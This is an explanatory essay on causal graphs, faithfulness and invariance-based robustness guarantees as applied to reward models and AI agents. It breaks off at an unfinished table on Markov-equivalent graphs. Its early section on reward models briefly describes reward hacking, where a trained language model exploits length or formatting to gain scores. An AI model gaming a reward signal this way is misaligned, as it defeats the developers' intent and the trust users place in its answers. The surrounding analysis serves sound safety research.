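# How much weight causal graph arguments can bear in machine learning safety claims

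## Causal graphs and the assumptions that turn them into guarantees

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The subject grew out of the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the biologist Sewall Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) names two later books as especially influential: *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and one by Judea Pearl. Machine learning researchers have since used causal graphs to argue that a trained system has some safety property, such as ignoring an irrelevant feature or treating groups of people alike.

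*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) contains a typical proposition about reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. These networks often give long answers high scores whether or not the answers are good. The proposition states that if developers add certain extra examples to the training data, they obtain a reward model for which "there is no causal edge from A to C". A stands for artifacts, which are features such as length and formatting that sway a preference without being part of the quality sought, and C is the preference label. The claim is therefore that length no longer influences which answer the model prefers. The two-sentence proof relies on a causal graph, and it assumes that the data are "faithful" to that graph and that two numbers summarise everything relevant about a pair of answers. How far can we trust an argument of this form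 if the graph omits a common cause, or if faithfulness fails?

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model learns from pairs. Someone reads a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the chance of a choice depends on the difference between scores:

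P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Nothing in this objective separates quality from whatever happens to accompany it. If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, then, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that looked only at which response was longer would do best by giving the longer one a lead of about 1.39 points, since σ(1.39) is 0.8. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores, and it finds the cheap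 points. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

### Arrows and interventions

The Stanford entry uses a gas grill to explain the arrows in a causal graph. The knob sets the gas level, the gas and igniter together determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the knob. On the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow that points into the flame and leaves the others in place. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x.

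Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates this with two genes that have the same strong correlation with a physical trait. Gene A causes the trait, so knocking it out weakens the trait. Gene B only shares a cause with the trait, so knocking it out changes nothing. The two genes are equally useful for predicting the trait, but only gene A is useful for deciding what to alter.

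If the shared cause W is on record, the analyst can correct for it. Suppose W influences both X and Y, and X influences Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w) P(y | x, w), summing over the values w,

whereas the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) weights the same terms by P(w | x). The two differ because observing X reveals something about W and setting X does not. An analyst who never measured W cannot evaluate the first formula at all.

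Counterfactual claims require stronger assumptions still. They concern what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different and everything unaffected by that change had stayed the same. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen take Y = 3X + U, where U is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and a case with X = 2 and Y = 6.5. The noise in that case must have been 0.5, so with X = 1 the outcome would have been exactly 3.5. Setting X = 1 in a new case gives only a distribution of outcomes, centred on 3. The claim that a reward model ignores length is most naturally a counterfactual one, that this answer would have received the same score had it been longer and otherwise equally good. This property is called counterfactual invariance. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, notes that no data exist at this level, because nobody observes the same case twice under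 different conditions, so conclusions must rest on assumptions about the mechanism. A reward model is easier to test than a patient in one respect, because an experimenter can score a second version of the same answer, but it is difficult to write a version that differs only in length.

### Reading independence off a graph

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. A rule called d-separation gives the independences that a graph implies. It uses the paths between two variables, which can follow arrows in either direction. Each variable between the ends of a path is the middle of a chain, a fork or a collider.

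- In a chain, knob → flame → meat, the knob setting helps to predict how well done the meat is. For someone who already knows the height of the flame, the knob adds nothing. Holding the middle variable fixed blocks the path.
- In a fork, chocolate ← wealth → Nobel prizes, the two outer variables go together because of a common cause. Countries that eat more chocolate do win more prizes per head, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest economic factors as the likely reason. If that is the whole story, the association disappears among equally rich countries. Here too, holding the middle variable fixed blocks the path.
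- In a collider, sprinkler → wet grass ← rain, the pattern reverses. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* imagines a sprinkler that turns on at random, so that its state carries no information about the weather. Somebody who sees wet grass and a sprinkler that is off will nonetheless conclude that it has probably rained. The path is closed until someone conditions on the middle variable, or on one of its effects, and then it opens.

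A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. The set d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

The collider rule also applies to data selection, because selecting data is a form of conditioning. If a rater favors answers that are long or accurate, a dataset that keeps only the answers the rater liked can show a negative correlation between length and accuracy, even if the two are unrelated among all answers.

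### The Markov condition and what it presupposes

D-separation is a property of the graph alone. The Markov condition connects it to data by requiring every d-separation in the graph to appear as an independence in the distribution. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable, P(variable | its parents).

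When the graph is right, there is good reason to believe the Markov condition. It follows as a theorem if each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The independence of the noise is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because it fails whenever something outside the graph influences two variables inside it. Such an unmeasured common cause is called a latent confounder, and causal sufficiency is the assumption that there are none. Spirtes and colleagues call a set of variables causally sufficient if every common cause of two or more of them either belongs to the set or has the same value throughout the population. When a set does not meet this requirement, they do not assume that the Markov condition holds for it.

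Suppose an unmeasured variable L causes both Y and Z, and there is no arrow between Y and Z. Y and Z will be correlated, and an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency will put an edge between them, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) shows. Some algorithms allow for latent confounders, but they are far from standard, and their graphs leave more arrowheads undetermined. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked twelve prominent algorithms for learning graphs from data. Its summary of the assumptions lists ten as able to cope with unfaithful distributions and none as able to cope with confounding.

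The Markov condition can also fail because of how the variables are chosen, even when the arrows are correct. The Stanford entry gives two examples of this. In the first, two variables share a component. If U = A + B and W = B + C, then U and W are correlated although neither causes the other. In the second, a variable is measured too coarsely. Suppose a quantity is the only common cause of two others, and the analyst records only whether it is high or low. The two effects stay correlated within the "high" group because the quantity still varies there and affects both.

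That second failure explains why reward-model arguments need sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information relevant to some quantity; for estimating the bias of a coin, the number of heads is enough and the order of the tosses is superfluous. In the reward-model setting, the assumption is that a quality signal S and an artifact signal A together capture everything about the prompt and the two responses that bears on the label:

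P(C | prompt, both responses) = P(C | S, A).

If raters react to the exact word count but A records only which answer is longer, the equation is false, and so is the graph's assumption that all influence passes through S and A.

A quantity is identifiable if the stated assumptions and the distribution of the data determine it uniquely. Independences alone often don't identify a graph. For example, the chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and they imply no other independences. But no other graph over these three variables implies the same independences as the collider X → Z ← Y, at least if there are no latent confounders.

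### Faithfulness, and three ways to break it

Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) summarizes this assumption as "no causation without correlation" and then disputes it. Three standard examples show how causation can exist without correlation.

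One is cancellation. Take three variables, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. X raises Y by 0.5, Y raises Z by 0.8, and X lowers Z directly by 0.4:

Y = 0.5X + noise
Z = 0.8Y − 0.4X + noise

The correlation between X and Z is the sum of the effect along the indirect path, 0.5 × 0.8, and the direct effect, −0.4, which is 0. X and Z are therefore uncorrelated even though X directly causes Z. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) describes a medical example from Hesslow. Birth control pills may promote thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis, so pill users might show no excess of cases overall.

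X does affect Z, even though raising X leaves Z unchanged on average. The average stays the same only as long as the other links do. If an intervention holds Y fixed, raising X by one unit lowers Z by 0.4. In a setting where X raises Y by only 0.2, the same change in X lowers Z by 0.24. This kind of independence is therefore a poor basis for predictions about new conditions.

The example also misleads about the other arrows. Its correlations are 0.5 between X and Y, 0.6 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Z. Now consider a rival model in which X and Z are unrelated causes of Y, with Y = 0.5X + 0.6Z + noise. It has exactly the same three correlations, and if all the noise is Gaussian, it has exactly the same joint distribution. No quantity of observational data can tell the two apart. Faithfulness selects the rival, because the rival's graph implies the independence of X and Z and the true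 graph does not. Yet under the true model an intervention that raises Y by one unit raises Z by 0.8, and under the rival it does nothing. (Without X the analyst would be in a different kind of trouble. X is a common cause of Y and Z, so anyone who failed to measure it would see a correlation of 0.6 and could take that for the effect, which is 0.8.)

The exclusive-or example involves no competing paths. X and Z are fair coin tosses, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whether X lands heads or tails, Y is 1 half of the time, so Y is independent of X, and likewise of Z. But turning over either coin always changes Y. Marx and colleagues add a biased third coin as noise and get the same result; the dependence appears only when X, Y and Z are considered together. This case is more troubling for claims about invariance, because a score could be statistically independent of a feature across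 a whole dataset even though changing the feature would change the score in every instance.

Defenders of faithfulness answer that both examples need a coincidence. The coefficients have to satisfy an exact equation, and the coins have to be exactly fair. If Z lands heads 60% of the time, X and Y become dependent. Spirtes and colleagues proved that in linear models the coefficients that violate faithfulness form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution violate it with probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats faithfulness as a methodological preference for graphs that explain an independence over graphs that merely permit it, and not as a truth about causation. This defence is weakened by near-cancellation, which finite samples cannot distinguish from exact cancellation. It is also weaker for machine learning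 systems, because the measure-zero argument depends on nobody having chosen the coefficients. A training procedure that penalises the correlation between length and reward searches for settings at which the correlation vanishes, and it can stop at settings where the effects merely cancel.

Deterministic relationships can violate faithfulness without any coincidence. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers X, its mean Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus noise. Y is a cause of Z, so X does not d-separate them in the causal graph. But Y and Z are independent given X, because anyone who has the whole list already knows the mean. X and Z are also independent given Y. In any graph where X d-separates Z from Y and Y d-separates Z from X, Z must also be d-separated from X and Y taken together. Here Z depends on the pair, so no graph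 over these variables is both Markov and faithful, whatever the numbers are.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows that the widely used PC algorithm fails on a chain X → Y → Z when Y is a function of X. The algorithm deletes both the edge between Y and Z and the edge between X and Z, which leaves Z connected to nothing. Such functional relationships are ordinary for language models, because word counts, bullet points and reading-level scores are all functions of a text.

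### Which inferences need faithfulness

The Markov condition and faithfulness license inferences in opposite directions, and an argument may need one without the other.

| Starting point | Inference | Assumption required |
|---|---|---|
| d-separation in the graph | Independence in the data | Markov condition, correct graph |
| Dependence in the data | Some open path in the graph | Markov condition |
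| Arrow in the graph | Dependence in the data | Faithfulness, correct graph |
| Independence in the data | No arrow in the graph | Faithfulness |

Suppose that an engineer knows how a system works, having built it, and that no route leads from length to the score. The Markov condition then implies that length and score are independent. Cancellation cannot invalidate this argument, because it only adds independences, but an error in the graph can. The most common such error is a latent confounder. If length and score have an unmeasured common cause, they will be correlated although neither affects the other. Data can also count against an argument in this direction. If two variables that the graph separates turn out to be dependent, the graph is wrong. Averin and colleagues mention this kind of check as a routine use of independence tests.

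The reverse argument starts with data in which length and label are independent and concludes that length has no influence on the label. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) attributes this inference, from independence to a causal effect of zero, to faithfulness. The Markov condition alone doesn't justify the conclusion, because it never implies that any two variables are dependent. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it satisfies the Markov condition for every possible distribution. The argument needs only the part of faithfulness that Marx and colleagues call adjacency faithfulness, the assumption that variables joined by an arrow remain dependent whatever else is held fixed. Cancellation, the exclusive-or and computed variables all violate even this weaker assumption. The proof of the proposition about length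 and preference labels also assumes that an arrow from A to C would have to produce a dependence.

### What "guarantee" can mean

Papers use the word "guarantee" for statements of quite different strength. A population theorem states what follows if the graph and the other assumptions are correct and the probability distribution is known exactly. In causal discovery, the corresponding ideal is an independence test that is always right, which Averin and colleagues say no real test achieves. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, support their method with experiments instead of formal guarantees for infinite data, on the grounds that practical settings often violate the assumptions behind such guarantees.

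A claim about a trained network concerns one particular set of weights, which a particular optimiser reached from a finite sample. Statistical learning theory offers a bridge from sample to population. For a class of functions with capacity h (the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way) and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

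expected error ≤ training error + √{[h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m}.

With h = 1,000, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.25. If the capacity is as large as the sample, the term exceeds 1 and the bound rules nothing out. The bound also concerns average error, not which features the network uses. The proof of the proposition about length refers to how the training examples were constructed and contains no step about what a network learns from them. Evidence about what the network learns has to come from the network itself, for instance from having it score pairs of answers that differ only in length.

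A deployment claim concerns behaviour on inputs that nobody has collected yet. The learning-theory bound assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" when this assumption fails. Their example is a vision system that recognises cows reliably but misses one standing on a beach. Using a reward model to train a language model also causes a distribution shift, because training changes the language model's answers to raise their scores, and the reward model must then score answers unlike those it learned from. A deployment claim therefore needs a reason to think that the relevant causal relations will stay the same when the inputs change. Neither a theorem about the training population nor a good test result on held-out data provides one.

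## The case for resting robustness on causal structure

Proponents of causal methods give a reason to expect some relations to stay the same in deployment. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that one can construct a setting in which any given fixed predictor does badly. Anyone who claims robustness therefore has to state what may change between settings and what may not. A causal graph is a systematic way to state this, because an intervention on one variable's mechanism leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, a property called modularity or autonomy.

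### Predicting from direct causes

Let Y be the quantity to predict. If a shift does not change the mechanism that produces Y, then Y depends on its direct causes in the same way before and after the shift, however much everything else changes. A predictor that uses only the direct causes therefore keeps its accuracy, but one that also uses the effects of Y may lose accuracy, because the shift may alter the mechanisms that link Y to its effects.

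A small example shows how much can be at stake. Let

Y = X₁ + N
X₂ = Y + W

where N and W are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect. In the training data the best predictor is ½X₁ + ½X₂. Its error is ½N − ½W, so its mean squared error is 0.5. A predictor that uses X₁ alone has a squared error of 1, and any procedure that minimises training error will prefer to use both features.

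Suppose that in deployment something sets X₂ to X₁ + 4. The two-feature prediction becomes X₁ + 2, its error becomes N − 2, and its mean squared error rises to 1 + 4 = 5. If the gap is k instead of 4, the mean squared error is 1 + k²/4, which has no upper limit. The predictor that uses X₁ alone still has a mean squared error of 1.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves the general statement for linear models and extends it to nonlinear ones. The result requires that no intervention acts on Y itself and that the noise in Y is independent of the noise in its ancestors, the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to Y. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) starts from a further result for linear models, that among all linear predictors, the one with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case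 squared error over all interventions on the features. Any other choice of coefficients leaves some multiple of a feature in the error, and an intervention can make that feature arbitrarily large.

This kind of guarantee is attractive because nobody has to predict how large the shift will be or which features it will affect. It holds for shifts of any size, as long as they are consistent with the graph, whereas guarantees based on the distance between training and deployment distributions become uninformative when that distance is large.

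The guarantee bounds a predictor's risk but does not necessarily make it low, as Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms, and the new patients have a different range of skin tones, which changes how one symptom looks. A model restricted to causes is safe, but it also discards any symptom that the shift did not affect. Jiang and Veitch consider the extreme case, in which Y causes all the measured features. With no direct causes of Y to use, the recommended predictor ignores its input. Their alternative permits a narrower class of shifts, in which only the distribution of an unobserved confounder changes, so that the predictor can use some effects of Y.

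A few labelled examples from the new setting can recover some of the lost accuracy. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with M candidate feature sets, each of which might be invariant, and n labelled examples from the new setting. If the sample from the old setting is large and the shift in the features is not too extreme, an analyst can reliably exploit the best candidate when its error is lower than the others' by roughly (log M)/n. When the gap is smaller, no algorithm can do so reliably. They also show that large structural shifts produce large gaps, so incomplete causal knowledge helps most when the new setting differs greatly from the old one.

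### Invariant causal prediction

The argument so far takes the direct causes as known. Peters and colleagues turn it around to find them. If the true causes predict Y in the same way in every environment, meaning every data source or experimental setting, then an analyst can discard any set of features whose relation to Y changes between environments. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

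1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test at level α whether the subset predicts Y with the same coefficients and the same error distribution in all environments.
2. Report the features that belong to every subset that survived its test.

The coverage statement is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported feature is a direct cause of Y. This holds because the output is the intersection of the sets that pass the test, so if the set of true causes passes, the output can contain no other feature. A valid test rejects the set of true causes with probability at most α.

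In the example above, suppose that X₁ averages 0 in one environment and 2 in another, and that all the mechanisms stay the same. The analyst can reject the empty set because the average of Y moves from 0 to 2. The analyst can also reject {X₂}, because the line that best predicts Y from X₂ has a different intercept in the second environment. The analyst can't reject {X₁} or {X₁, X₂}, and X₁ is the only feature in both, so the method returns X₁. If the second environment had changed only X₂, the distribution of Y would have been the same in both environments. The analyst could not have rejected the empty set, and the method would have returned no features.

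The coverage statement does not assume faithfulness, and Peters and colleagues construct a cancellation that violates it. Y is the sum of two causes, P and Q, plus noise, and Q equals −P plus noise. There are three environments: one without interventions, one with P set to 0 and one with Q set to 0. If the noise terms of P and Q have the same distribution, then Y has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and the method reports neither cause, but it also reports no false ones. Cancellation reduces the method's power, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

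The method's guarantee can support the claim that a feature is a cause but never the claim that it is not, because the method may omit any number of true causes. A developer therefore cannot use a report that leaves out response length to show that length does not influence preference labels.

Peters and colleagues checked the error rate of invariant causal prediction on simulated linear models with Gaussian noise, using 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each. It reported a false cause at most about 5% of the time, the level they had set. Every other method reported a false cause at least 40% of the time in some settings. But invariant causal prediction was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian distributions, was best in 54.

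### What a latent confounder does

Suppose now that an unmeasured variable U influences both the feature and the target:

X₁ = U + V
Y = X₁ + U + N

with U, V and N independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. The variance of X₁ is 2 and its covariance with Y is 3, so the slope that regression finds is 3/2. A high X₁ suggests a high U, and regression credits X₁ with part of U's contribution.

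This is an advantage on the training distribution, where the fitted slope has a mean squared error of 1.5, against 2 for the causal slope. But if something outside the system sets X₁ to a value x, then X₁ no longer carries any information about U. The error of the fitted predictor is then −0.5x + U + N, and its mean square is 2 + x²/4. That is 6 at x = 4 and 27 at x = 10, while the mean squared error of the causal slope stays at 2.

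The analyst in this example followed the recipe by building a model that uses only X₁, the one measured direct cause of Y. The recipe failed because U + N, the part of Y that X₁ does not explain, is correlated with X₁, which violates the second condition of Peters and colleagues. The analyst could not detect this problem from even a large sample of X₁ and Y from a single environment.

Data from several environments can at least reveal that something is wrong. If a second environment raises X₁ by 2 and leaves U alone, Y rises by 2 on average, whereas the fitted line predicts a rise of 3. With enough data, the test rejects {X₁}. It also rejects the empty set, so no subset passes, and invariant causal prediction returns no causes. But Peters and colleagues note that a wrong set may pass its test when the model is misspecified. They show that, under further assumptions, the output in that case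 still contains only ancestors of Y, some of which may be indirect causes.

### Instruments and anchor regression

The second environment can also be used to fix the problem. It raised both X₁ and Y by 2, and the ratio of these changes is the causal slope, 1. The environment label serves here as an instrument, a variable that affects X₁ and is connected with Y only through X₁. Peters and colleagues use this idea in their method by looking for coefficients γ such that Y − γX has the same distribution in every environment. The coverage statement still holds, although a brute-force search takes time exponential in the number of features.

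The remedy replaces one assumption about unmeasured variables with another. If the second environment had raised U by 1 instead, X₁ would have gone up by 1 and Y by 2, and the ratio would have been 2. The analyst cannot tell from the averages of X₁ and Y which of these happened. Good instruments are also hard to find for text. A randomly assigned instruction to write more would change the length of a response, but it would probably also change the content and so affect raters by a second route.

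Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose anchor regression for cases in which the instrument may be imperfect. An anchor A is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the experimental batch or the data source. Unlike an instrument, it may act directly on Y or on the hidden confounder. The method splits the prediction error into a part that A can predict linearly and a remainder, and it chooses the coefficients b that minimise

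E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part that A predicts)²].

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental-variable estimate. The main theorem shows that this penalised error equals the worst-case squared error over a class of additive shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which A already moves the system, and γ sets their maximum strength.

Their worked example has an anchor A that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, a hidden confounder H, and the equations X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise. All the noise terms and H have variance 1. Least squares gives a slope of 5/3 and the causal slope is 1. For γ = 5 the formula gives 9/7. If a shift replaces A by a fixed amount, the equations imply these squared errors:

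| Slope | Shift of 0 | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (1.67) | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal (1.00) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 minimises the worst-case error over shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal slope does better only for shifts larger than about 3.5. So even when an analyst can identify the causal slope, it is the best choice only if they expect large shifts.

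The causal slope is also the best choice only for shifts in the features. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a second example, in which the hidden confounder itself shifts and the causal slope does worse than every alternative at every size of shift. In the equations above, raising H by t adds 4t² to the squared error of the causal slope but only 1.78t² to that of least squares, because the higher least-squares slope picks up some of H's influence through X. Making a model robust to interventions on X can therefore move its coefficients in the opposite direction from making it robust to changes in the confounder.

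With latent confounders, only a bounded guarantee remains, and it requires strong assumptions. The system must be linear, the shifts must be additive, and future shifts must be similar in direction to those the anchor has already produced. Under these assumptions, the analyst does not need faithfulness or a complete list of common causes. However, the causal coefficients are no longer identifiable if the anchor acts on Y or on the confounder.

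### The claim that robust agents must have causal models

The arguments above support causal knowledge as one route to robustness. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue that it is the only route to broad robustness. They prove that an agent which copes with enough shifts must have learned a causal model, whatever its architecture or training. The result applies to deep learning systems too, even though they often generalise without anyone giving them a graph.

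In their setting, an agent sees some variables, makes one decision D, and receives a utility U that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a causal graph over a set of variables C, each with finitely many values. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. For example, it may set the variable to a constant or flip a yes to a no. A mixture applies one such intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The task assumes that the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility, and that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment.

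- Theorem 1: for almost all such tasks, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility.
- Theorem 2: if the policies have regret of at most δ, they determine an approximate model. The errors in its probabilities grow linearly with δ when δ is small, and the graph may lack arrows that represent weak effects.
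- Theorem 3: conversely, a correct and causally sufficient model is enough to work out optimal policies under any intervention that replaces the variables' mechanisms. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows linearly with the error.

The proof uses the agent's decisions to infer probabilities. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing a binary variable Y correctly and 0 otherwise, and an observer wants to know p, the probability that Y = 1 after an intervention sets another variable X to 0. If p is above one half, the agent guesses 1 under this intervention. It guesses 0 under an intervention that sets Y to 0. The observer then offers the agent mixtures in which the first intervention occurs with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The expected advantage of guessing 1 over guessing 0 is q(2p − 1) − (1 − q), which is zero at q = 1/(2p). If the agent's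 guess flips at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8.

The observer repeats the exercise with X set to 1. If the flip comes at a different q, X influences Y. Once the observer knows how Y responds to X, another flip point, measured without setting X, reveals the distribution of X. The general proof works backwards in this way from the utility to its causes, then to their causes, and so on. The observer needs only the agent's choices, the utility function and the list of variables.

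Richens and Everitt ran the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables. They recovered causal models from agents with bounded regret and compared the errors in the graph and joint distribution, at different levels of regret, with the errors from random guessing. Two variables allow only three acyclic graphs, so the experiment illustrates the algorithm but provides little evidence of how well it would work in a realistic environment.

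The contrapositive of the theorems is the most useful form for assessing robustness claims. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a classifier trained on features and labels from one source. The same joint distribution can arise whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels, and the two cases require different predictions after a shift. The theorems therefore support the view that causal structure matters, but they do not show that a particular developer has the right graph. Even Theorem 3, which guarantees robustness, assumes the graph is correct.

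### The conditions of the theorems

"Almost all" means that the tasks for which Theorem 1 fails have measure zero, as in the defence of faithfulness. Richens and Everitt give an exception in which X controls only the variance of Y and the utility is D + Y. Changing X never changes the expected utility, so nothing about X can be learned from the agent's decisions. They regard such cases as finely tuned. Here too, the defence is weaker when people choose the parameters. Engineers who add noise to data to protect privacy usually give it a mean of zero on purpose, so the setting that controls the amount of noise changes only the variance, as X does.

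The proof also relies on a mild form of faithfulness. It compares interventions that fix every variable except one, which reveal the effects hidden in the cancellation and exclusive-or examples. Unfaithful data is therefore little problem for an argument that can use interventions this rich.

Latent confounders are a more serious problem. The theorems don't require the agent to observe a common cause, but they do require the set C to include it and the agent to keep its regret low under interventions on it. Richens and Everitt note that a causally sufficient set always exists, but an evaluator still has to write one down. Suppose the evaluator leaves out the U that influenced both X₁ and Y. The proof equates the distribution of Y when all the other variables are set with its distribution among cases where Y's parents happen to have those values. Without U, the two differ. Setting X₁ to x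 gives Y an average of x, while cases observed with X₁ = x have an average of 1.5x. A model rebuilt from interventions on X₁ and Y alone would give the correct effect of X₁ but the wrong joint distribution.

The range of shifts is very wide. A binary variable has four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, so ten binary variables have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, not counting mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set would still imply some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it. They also suggest that safety researchers could extract causal models from capable agents and use them to apply formal definitions of harm, deception or fairness. But to know that an extracted model is accurate, researchers must know that the agent's regret is low under all these interventions, and anyone able to check that by experiment could measure most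 of the causal effects directly.

Finally, the original theorems exclude tasks in which the decision affects the environment. They cover ordinary classification and regression, but not most control problems or most reinforcement learning. They also cover a reward model that scores a fixed set of responses, but they stop applying once its scores shape the responses it scores, as happens in language-model training.

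### Extensions and replies

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove that last restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that robust agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions affect the environment, as a robot's do in a factory. Their algorithm for extracting the model can use prior causal knowledge, and they apply the results to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

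*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and a co-author, addresses a related question in which the environment stays fixed and the goals vary. An agent with low regret over a rich enough family of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of how the environment moves from one state to the next. This condition is weaker than the one in the earlier result, because Richens and Everitt had shown that optimal policies for all domain shifts determine the optimal policies for every other utility in the same environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to environments that are random or only partly visible.

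An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the 2024 theorems as a real advance but raises two objections. One is that the agent receives a description of the intervention as an input, whereas real agents have to notice changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection. They argue that coping with an announced shift is easier than coping with an unannounced one, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one. This reply only partly succeeds, because their proof uses shifts that remove all of the agent's observations, and an agent without observations cannot discover by itself that anything has changed. An agent can therefore achieve low regret under every shift in the proof only if it is told about the shifts.

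The other objection is to the phrase "world model". The theorems show that an observer could reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices, but not that any component of the agent represents or consults that graph. The post compares this with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, by which an observer can derive a utility function from a person's consistent bets without assuming that the person calculates with one. The objection seems right, and it limits what the theorems can contribute to interpretability. It matters less for claims about robustness, because those are about behaviour.

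Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, take up the case of an agent that nobody informs. Their agent sees only its own history and has to work out from it which environment, or domain, it is in. They suppose that two domains share a state in which they call for different actions, and that any nearly optimal policy reaches this state with probability at least ρ. Let the right actions there be better by at least g, let later rewards count less by a discount factor γ per step, and let the agent fall short of the optimum by at most ε. If the agent arrives at time t in both domains, the distributions of its memory contents at that state must differ, in total variation distance, by at least

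1 − 2ε/(ργᵗg).

A distance of 1 means the memory contents never coincide, and 0 means they have the same distribution. With ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.8, g = 1 and ε = 0.1, the distance must be at least 0.75.

This result concerns what the agent stores, so it comes closer to a claim about internal structure, but it is weaker than the claim that the agent has a causal model. To recover each domain's local dynamics from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is enough to predict the value of actions for an additional family of goals that they design to probe what happens one step ahead. Without that assumption, an agent can perform well and still fail to distinguish two domains with different causal structures, as long as the same actions work in both.

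## The case against: what data cannot settle about a graph

The guarantees for causal predictors depend on having the right graph, and critics argue that observational data often cannot identify it. Some pairs of graphs fit every possible observational dataset equally well. Unlimited data would distinguish other pairs, but nobody can say in advance how much data is enough, even when faithfulness holds exactly.

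### Graphs that no observational data can separate

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independences. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, gives the standard criterion. Equivalent graphs join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes are not joined to each other. Three labelled variables allow 25 acyclic graphs, and the criterion sorts them into 11 classes:

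| Graphs over X, Y and Z | Number of classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|
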